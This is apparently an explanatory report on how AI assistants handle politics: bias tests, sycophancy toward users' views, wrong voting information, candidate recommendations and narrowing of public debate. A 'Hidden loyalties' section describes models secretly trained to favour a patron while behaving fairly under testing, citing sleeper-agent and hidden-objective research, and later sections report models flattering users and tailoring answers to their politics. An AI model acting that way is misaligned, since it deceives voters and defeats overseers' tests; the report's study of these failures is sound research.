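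Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew were circulating, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to obtain misinformation. Its result shows what a chatbot can repeat under pressure, and the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use. Data voids also explain more of the pattern than broad corruption of the models, which should affect well-covered subjects too. The network can still do harm by filling a void before journalists do, particularly in a small language or in the last days of a campaign. Repeating the tests with search switched off would help show whether any of the network's claims have also entered the models through training.

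### Hidden loyalties

All the changes described so far leave some trace in a prompt, a link or a pattern of refusals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a change that might leave none, in which someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. They worry mainly that such models could help a few people seize power, especially once governments and armed forces depend on AI. An assistant with a hidden loyalty could also treat political questions fairly in nearly every conversation, including any test, and favour its patron only when the stakes were high.

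Nobody has publicly documented such a loyalty in an assistant that people use, but experiments suggest that it is possible to hide one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Auditors can sometimes find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim that had nothing to do with politics. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team did not find it and, like voters, journalists and most researchers who use an assistant, could only converse with the model.

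A company would have commercial reasons not to plant a secret loyalty in its model, because it could lose customers, staff and government contracts if exposed. It would also have to keep the loyalty secret. One employee can edit a prompt alone, but retraining a model usually involves data, records and colleagues, any of whom might talk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that this protection weakens as AI systems take over the work of people who might object. It also fails if a lone insider or an intruder plants the loyalty without the company's knowledge.

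Competition between assistants helps users who compare their answers. Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of the races in the Convovo study, so anyone who asked both would have seen that at least one was slanted. But most people have little reason to ask a second assistant, and some prefer one that shares their politics. Grok's "non-woke" branding is aimed at those users. Competition also can't correct a slant that a government requires of every provider in the country.

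## Do assistants lean, flatter or make mistakes when voters ask them?

An assistant can give a voter a poor answer even if no one has tampered with it. It might favour one party's positions, tell users what they want to hear, or get a registration deadline wrong. Researchers have tested for all three faults, and their results depend heavily on how they ask the questions.

### Political questionnaires

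The first studies gave language models the questionnaires that people use to find their place on the political spectrum. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 of these tests soon after its release, and later tested 24 models, most of which came out left of centre. Fabio Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a questionnaire first as itself and then as a supporter of a particular party or politician. Its own answers resembled the ones it gave as a Democrat in the United States, a Lula supporter in Brazil and a Labour supporter in Britain.

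These questionnaires force a model to choose from a short list of answers, such as "agree" or "strongly disagree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often gave different answers when they could reply freely, and that small changes in wording could also change the answers. Few voters ask an assistant to choose from a list, so a questionnaire score may not describe what they read.

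A model's answers to a political questionnaire also don't necessarily predict how it judges a concrete proposal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss online voting guide, and found the usual lean to the left. Barmettler then showed leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and told them to vote yes or no. On the questionnaire, the eight models in both tests agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

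The referendum test also has the problem of forcing a choice. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome 47 times out of 48, but the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, so the model may have learned some of the results in training.

A questionnaire can also give a model clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard audits partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be running them. Models lean less to the left when the user claims to be conservative. If they are right, a single score describes how a model treats one kind of user, and others may see a different lean.

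### Writing requests and readers' ratings

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test, *IssueBench*, from requests that people had made to chatbots. They combined 212 political issues with 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", both taken from public collections of conversations. They then ran a large sample of these combinations on eight models from late 2024 and used another model to classify each reply on a five-step scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

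None of these requests specified a stance, but GPT-4o-mini's writing consistently favoured one side on 111 of the 212 issues. Few people would object to some of those stances, such as its opposition to domestic violence. But it also consistently supported gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion. On 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models' stances with the views of Democratic and Republican voters on a polling website. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of these issues, and more one-sided than either party's voters on ten.

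The website's users are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The results also do not show where the lean came from. For example, a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness rather than because Democrats support it.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of replies from 24 models to 30 political questions, without naming the models, and collected 180,126 ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models'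 replies as left-leaning.

Agreement between the parties makes it less likely that the ratings reflect only Republican distrust of technology companies. But readers may not notice when a reply leaves out an important fact, and they may see slant in an accurate statement they dislike.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts test

A developer can avoid having to define the political centre by checking whether a model gives both sides the same quality of help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that works this way:

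1. Anthropic writes two requests on the same topic from opposing sides. One might ask for an essay in favour of the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republican approach. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and includes arguments, stories, analysis and jokes.
2. The model answers each request in a separate conversation.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the two replies on three criteria. Even-handedness means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused either request.
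4. Anthropic averages the grades, counting every pair equally.

The table gives even-handedness scores from Anthropic and from Phan and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's public set of pairs with GPT-5.5 as the grader.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tester and date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic, November 2025 |
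| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
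| Grok 4.3 | 53% | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |

Anthropic considers the top four models in its November test about equal. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and acknowledges that such differences may have affected the results. It also acknowledges that the test mostly covers American politics, examines only one reply to each request, and might give different results with another grader.

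To check its grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same replies. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models were consistent with each other, but two models that learned from much of the same text could overlook the same kinds of slant.

The large gap between Grok 4's 96% and Grok 4.3's 53% is hard to interpret. xAI may have changed the model's behaviour between versions, but the two tests also used different graders and possibly different settings. Someone would have to test both versions under the same conditions to find out whether the behaviour changed.

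### How a slanted pair can pass

Suppose one user asks for a short argument in favour of raising the minimum wage, and another asks for an argument against it. An assistant might write these two replies:

- **For:** "Research shows that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty. Although some employers may cut hours, most workers come out ahead."
- **Against:** "Critics claim that a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Some employers may cut hours, although most workers come out ahead."

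The first reply attributes its main argument to research and ends with a benefit, while the second attributes its argument to critics and ends by conceding the other side's point. A grader could still pass the pair if it looked mainly at what they share: each has two sentences, one main argument and one "although", and the assistant refused neither request. A person who read only the second reply would have little reason to suspect that supporters of the increase had received a better one.

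Under Anthropic's instructions, paired replies should offer comparable evidence, so a strict grader might catch this, but graders apply those instructions differently. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude marked as failing, in which both replies were helpful but one was clearer and more persuasive.

Phan and colleagues designed a separate measure for this kind of slant. Their grader reads both replies together and checks them for 38 techniques, such as selective caveats and unequal demands for proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, although both scored at least 90% on Anthropic's test. These figures are averages on a three-level scale, so they do not mean that some 60% of the pairs were unfair. They do show that a model can score high for equal help while its replies often differ in wording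 and emphasis.

Some of those differences were obvious. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws and extremist movements.

### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, worded with slants ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutral question is about the border's role in security, while a charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

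A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Replies to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

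OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If 0.5% of responses were political, roughly the share that Free Systems found for Claude conversations, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones. The evaluation also excluded web search, which can determine what an assistant tells voters about candidates.

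### Other languages and countries

Both companies concentrated on American politics in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. Each model argued for a position, argued against it, and wrote neutrally about the topic, and the researchers measured where the neutral text fell between the two arguments. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. No language leaned one way on every topic, so a developer could not correct the lean with one adjustment per language.

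Wording mattered even more, as about 88% of the variation came from differences between the ten prompts on the same topic in the same language. One reply is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual position. The language effect is also less certain than it appears from the ratio, because every model received the same translations, and an odd word choice could have affected all their replies.

Amayuelas and colleagues also graded 12,318 pairs of arguments with a method modelled on Anthropic's, and found that 14.5% were uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics, with only 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The overall share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on which of three graders scored them. That range is wide enough to cover most of the differences between leading models on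 Anthropic's test, though the graders agreed on which topics were worst.

When asked about international politics, a model may argue from a scenario about one country but reject the premise of a matching scenario about another. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared models' responses to such pairs. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8%.

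### Why assistants flatter people

A model can be fair to both parties on average and still tell each user what that user wants to hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that this tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from how developers train assistants. People rank several replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings.

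Training can teach an assistant to flatter users even if nobody intends it. Suppose a user writes that a tax cut paid for itself, and the assistant drafts one reply that agrees and another that politely disputes it. If the people ranking such replies choose agreement even slightly more often, the reward model trained on their rankings will score agreement higher. The more the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, the more it will agree, including when the user is wrong.

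Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same personal situations, according to a summary in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026). If people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the chatbots would do so in nearly 60. Talking with a sycophantic chatbot left users more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users also trusted and preferred the sycophantic versions, so a company that relies on user ratings could make the problem worse while appearing to improve its product.

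### Answers that change with the user's politics

Timoneda tested political flattery directly in 7,500 conversations with six models. A scripted user revealed a political view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda randomly assigned the view and kept the rest of the script the same. Two models judged whether each answer took a position and scored positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

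| Model | Answers that took no position | Average positions, by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answers moved towards the user's views. Its answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged close to the middle. Grok rarely answered, but when it did, it took strongly anti-abortion positions with strong conservatives and more moderate ones with liberals. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. This is also unequal treatment, even though Claude's positions were mostly moderate.

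Users cannot easily detect these differences, because someone who receives a refusal has no way to know that the assistant answered a person with other views. An average score can also hide the differences, since a model that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that agrees with each side in turn can both average 5.

All six models adapted to the user's taste when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so they probably adapted less on abortion because of their developers' choices rather than an inability to flatter. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six did not change their position for any user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. On abortion, an older version, Grok 3, had moved towards both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives.

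Timoneda's users stated their views at length and then insisted on an answer, which probably made the models accommodate them more than they would in response to a casual question. Where a model mostly refused to answer, its average positions are based on a small and possibly unusual set of answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also served as the judges, but the main results held with either judge alone.

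Feedback from users could strengthen the tendency. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) tested whether models would learn to tailor their political answers to the user's party. One small model, Mistral-7B, gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions. A smaller Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%, so the effect is not inevitable.

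### Memory and personalisation

Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations, so a person who mentioned their politics in March may get an answer shaped by it in October without raising the subject again.

Facts stored in a model's memory can make its answers less accurate, even when the facts are true and relevant. In *Memadapter* (2026), accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% when models were given such memories along with the questions. The memories turned 19.4% of previously correct answers wrong, and every one of those wrong answers followed the memory. The questions came from tests designed to expose this problem, so the drop in ordinary use is probably smaller.

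The form of the memory also affects sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models that received short extracted memories were sycophantic 2.38 times as often on science questions as models that received the original chat history. Summaries of the conversations cut the rate to less than half that of the standard memory system. A model may treat an isolated note that a user "opposes immigration" as an instruction to agree, even though the full conversation might show that the user was asking for counterarguments.

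It is less clear whether personalisation makes people easier to influence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and the control group's had no personal information. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice than the control group.

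However, people whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster over the week. These analyses were exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. The study also did not cover politics or measure flattery, and people may react differently to an assistant they have used for a year. Still, the study does not support the idea that personalisation by itself makes users compliant.

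### Wrong answers about voting

Results from tests of election information also vary widely. In an early 2024 test reported by PBS, Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong. Meta's Llama 2 told voters they could vote by text message in California, using a service that does not exist.

Answers have improved since then, but not enough for voters to rely on them. The States United Democracy Center (2026), which examined nearly 1,000 responses from late 2025 and early 2026, reports that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains that this matters because registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places differ between states, and sometimes between counties, and change from one election to the next. An assistant can find a real government page and still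 give the voter a deadline from the wrong year.

During the midterm campaign, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on politics and other news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines very different faults. The most important figure for voters is that nearly 36% of these answers contained at least one factual error, though this counts a minor slip the same as a wrong election date. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors, so checking that an answer has links is not enough.

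Results from Britain were similar. Before the 2026 Scottish election, the think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, as Anchor Change reports. The answers included invented scandals, wrong election dates and false claims that voters needed identification at polling stations.

Developers can reduce one source of error by having the assistant look up recent information. Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. These figures don't measure how often the models then answered correctly.

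Searching can also bring in false stories. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard tests in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. A year later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported much better results on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The two tests used different questions and a different mix of products, so they don't show how much chatbots improved.

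### Recommending a candidate

Some voters want advice as well as facts, and assistants sometimes give it. Just before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

It can be hard to judge a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote in the mayoral primary to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two. Claude told her to vote for Karen Bass, the incumbent, rather than Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced. The advice served the voter's stated aim, so it was not necessarily slanted, but its quality depended on an accurate reading of the polls. If Bass was already safe, a vote for Raman would have done more to stop Pratt.

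The Dutch data protection authority ran a more systematic test before the October 2025 general election. It gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and compared their recommendations with those of established online voting guides. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The chatbots almost never recommended some smaller parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties' positions. The authority advised people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote.

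A test of left-right balance could have missed this failure, because one of the two favoured parties is on the left and the other on the right. The failure misleads voters whose best match is a smaller or more centrist party. In *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, Summer describes a BBC test before the 2026 election to the Welsh parliament, another contest with several parties. There too, popular chatbots gave inaccurate and confusing answers about how invented voters should vote.

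### Search engines and voting guides

Assistants' error rates are more useful when compared with those of whatever voters would use instead. The Dutch test compared assistants with voting guides for choosing a party, and the guides did better. A guide asks everyone the same questions and compares their answers with the parties' stated positions. Its choice of questions can still mislead, but people who give the same answers get the same result, and outsiders can check its method.

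For a deadline or a polling place, the best alternative to a chatbot is the official election website, if the voter can find it. Search engines are harder to compare with chatbots, partly because they show AI summaries. NPR tested the largest search engines alongside the chatbots and concluded that the AI summaries in some products may call for more caution than the chatbots do. A voter who switches from ChatGPT to a search engine might therefore get a worse AI answer, unless they scroll past the summary. The major tests of election answers also did not measure how often people make mistakes when they search for themselves.

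Some Americans rely on chatbots for races that get little coverage, and voting guides may also be missing for those races. An assistant's answer may be better than a guess, but the assistant has little information to draw on, and the voter has few ways to check what it says.

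## Does AI make public debate more uniform?

An assistant that is accurate and fair to both parties can still contribute to homogenisation by giving millions of people much the same answer.

### How debate could narrow by itself

Developers train the leading models on much of the same public text and then post-train them on similar human preferences. If a hundred residents ask various assistants to help them write to the council about free buses, most of the drafts might discuss passenger numbers, the cost and the case for a trial. One resident might otherwise have written about night-shift workers, and another about how inspectors treat teenagers. If they start from an assistant's draft, the council may never hear those points. Some letters and articles written this way then go online, where assistants can retrieve them and developers can collect them to train later models.

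Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, calls the extreme outcome "knowledge collapse", the progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they believe is available and worth having. Their beliefs matter because an archive is useless if everyone thinks it isn't worth visiting.

Peterson simulated 25 people who could learn from the full range of knowledge or from an AI source that left out the extremes. Whatever they learned fed into a shared picture of the world. When the AI source was 20% cheaper, the shared picture ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when both sources cost the same. The AI source in this version omitted more than a third of the range, and the effect was minimal when it left out only very rare knowledge. The effect was also smaller when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become valuable and went looking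 for it.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same term for a different process. Someone who works through a problem learns about their own case and adds a little to what their community knows. If an AI system solves the problem for them, they have no reason to make the effort, so the community's knowledge can shrink. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that collapse happens in this model only if people sharply reduce their effort. A voter who would otherwise have read nothing about a ballot measure doesn't reduce common knowledge by asking a chatbot.

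The loop through the web is hard to monitor. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the main arguments about a policy, then write every sentence of the article themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that AI-text detectors would not flag such an article, although its substance came from a model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results can create the same problem, but AI makes derivative articles much easier to produce.

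### Different models, the same arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and AI models on the same questions. They collected 1,039 human essays from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums, and had five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) write 23,381 essays. Another model extracted the arguments and judged which ones substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs of main arguments, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

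Their main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments that match no other argument in the sample. An argument is more likely to have a match in a larger sample, so the researchers compared people and models at the same sample size. Suppose a debate has five arguments and only two, A and B, match. The other three are unique in any sample. Six different samples of three include A, and three of those leave out B, so A is unique half the time. The same is true of B. The unique rate for samples of three therefore averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5, or 0.8. With all five arguments in the sample, it is 0.6.

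| What the researchers compared | Unique among people | Unique among models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six recent Boston Review forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting arguments for a shared main argument, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments for a shared main argument, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

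One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the habits that prevent disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar case, while others wrote about religious purification rituals, advertising that exploits social anxiety, and cultural differences. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of the human ones. A habit of balance may partly explain why the models' essays are so alike, since careful two-sided answers tend to resemble one another.

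The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates the difference between models and ordinary people. For the Times debates, the researchers reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which hides any variation among essays by the same model. The human writers were also invited contributors, and editors have good reason to invite people who disagree. A thousand letters written to a politician without AI would probably repeat one another more than the contributors' essays did. But the gap in supporting arguments is harder to explain this way, because those essays already agreed on the main point. Memorised essays are also unlikely to explain the gap, which persisted in recent forums, including some held after three of the models had finished training.

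Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Kim and colleagues told models to make a set of essays as different as possible, between 45% and 82% of each model's main arguments in the Times debates were unique. A typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%. Together, the models produced nearly every argument that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. The models also made many arguments that none of the human writers had made. Some of these might improve a debate, and some of the missing human arguments might be rare because they are weak, but the study did not measure quality.

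The researchers also tested whether six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, prefer common arguments. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one of these results could be due to chance. A developer that used such scores in post-training could therefore reinforce the arguments that models already make most often. It is unclear from the scores whether the common arguments are better or just more familiar.

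### More varied than before, but less varied than the web

A model might keep choosing the same main argument while drawing on a growing range of facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) measured the range of factual claims in models' answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and events from the history of 12 countries. They split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

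A simple count of distinct claims would give a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears in every reply. The researchers instead used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places. If *p* is the share of each claim, the formula is:

D = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Suppose that when a model makes a claim about rent control, half the time it is that rent control protects existing tenants, a quarter of the time that it discourages building, and a quarter of the time that landlords neglect repairs. The sum of *p* ln *p* is about −1.04, so D is e^1.04, or about 2.8. This means the model's output is as diverse as if it were spread evenly over 2.8 claims. If the claim about tenants made up 90% of the output and the other two 5% each, D would be only about 1.5, although a simple count would still give three.

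Diversity rose over three years in every model family except Qwen, which is good evidence that models don't inevitably become more repetitive. But every system was less diverse than a set of up to 40 pages from a Google search. The search results scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, at 2,621. Larger models were also less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same account. Smaller models may also make more mistakes, which could raise their scores because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

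Giving models search results made their answers more diverse, but the benefit was larger for American topics than for those of many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the United States. For five of the eight countries they could test, the answers also reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language.

The comparison with search describes what is available on the web rather than what people read. Few voters open 40 pages about a ballot measure. If most read only the AI summary or the first link, they too depend on a narrow source. A curious reader, or a journalist looking for a new angle, can still find more through search.

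### Which solutions get mentioned

News media can influence politics by making some subjects more prominent than others, which researchers call agenda-setting. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) argue that a few widely used models could gain similar power. They asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change and compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions.

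The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for small base models. Mentions of social and political approaches and of alternative economic systems became rarer. On questions about poverty and homelessness, post-training made models more likely to suggest retraining and universal basic income, and less likely to suggest reforming pensions or how landlords operate.

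Some of this narrowing may come from the questions. In many of them, the models had to name the "best" or "most promising" solution in a sentence, which leaves room for only one or two ideas, and renewable energy is a reasonable choice. Peter and colleagues also accept that some narrowing is desirable, because post-training removes toxic and inaccurate material. The models did not all change in the same way. Nuclear power became rarer in the answers of the open post-trained models, but the commercial models in the study mentioned it much more often.

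Telling the commercial models to brainstorm before answering restored some of the lost variety. A model specially trained on climate questions stayed closer to the base models' range, though it still neglected some topics. Peter and colleagues therefore favour using a larger number of specialised models over relying on a few general ones.

### Whether people become more alike

Uniform answers can narrow debate only if people use them. The best evidence that people do concerns writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual stories more creative but less varied as a group. It also cites Yakura and colleagues, who found changes in people's online language after language models became popular.

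*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2024) examined argumentative essays that people wrote with language models. Essays written with a post-trained model were more alike, but those written with a base model were not. The text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came mainly from the model's text. In the earlier experiment with an opinionated writing aid, by contrast, people's opinions also changed.

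Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, calculate how far shared assistance would make writers' styles converge. In one version of their mathematical model, each writer's style settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where *r* is the style the writer prefers, *q* is the language model's style and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer prefers to open 10% of paragraphs with a question, another prefers 50%, and the language model does so 30% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 20% and 40%, so the gap between them halves.

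If the developer keeps retraining the model on what these writers produce, their shared style changes but the differences between them stay the same size. Personalised models can preserve more of those differences. Conforming makes each writer clearer but reduces variety for everyone, so writers may conform more than is good for them as a group. These effects concern style, and people who write alike can still disagree about everything else.

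In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, either about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. All six models changed opinions in similar ways, but participants' opinions spread out slightly, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale. That was not significantly different from the control group, so the safest reading is that the conversations did not make opinions more uniform.

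The researchers compared this with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Average opinions shifted in broadly similar directions after the polls and the chatbot conversations. But the polls reduced the spread of opinions by 0.13 and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31, while the chatbots left that gap almost unchanged. People in the polls had to answer one another, which may be why they moved closer together.

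A conversation of about ten minutes cannot show what years of use would do. Assistants also adapt to their users, which makes everyone less likely to converge on one opinion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked conversations on controversial topics and found that influence ran both ways, with the chatbot's position also shifting towards the user's. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that when people with similar politics talk online, AI-assisted replies amplify the views they already share.

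Arguments could therefore become more alike within each camp while the camps stay just as far apart. A survey that measured only support for rent control would miss this, because the lost variety would be in the reasons people give. To detect it, researchers could give AI assistants to a random half of participants for several months, then ask everyone to explain their opinions without AI help.

### When agreement is the aim

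Some convergence is useful. A town that has to decide on a bus scheme needs a proposal that many people can accept, and AI may help to write one. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in small groups:

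1. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of these predictions selects the best ones.
4. The members vote on those drafts and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new versions, and they vote again.

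The study involved 5,734 people. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards, but people who only read one another's opinions were not. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

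Those results come from the developer's own researchers, who studied groups of no more than five. The process also differed from asking a chatbot for an essay, because participants wrote down their own views before the system drafted anything.

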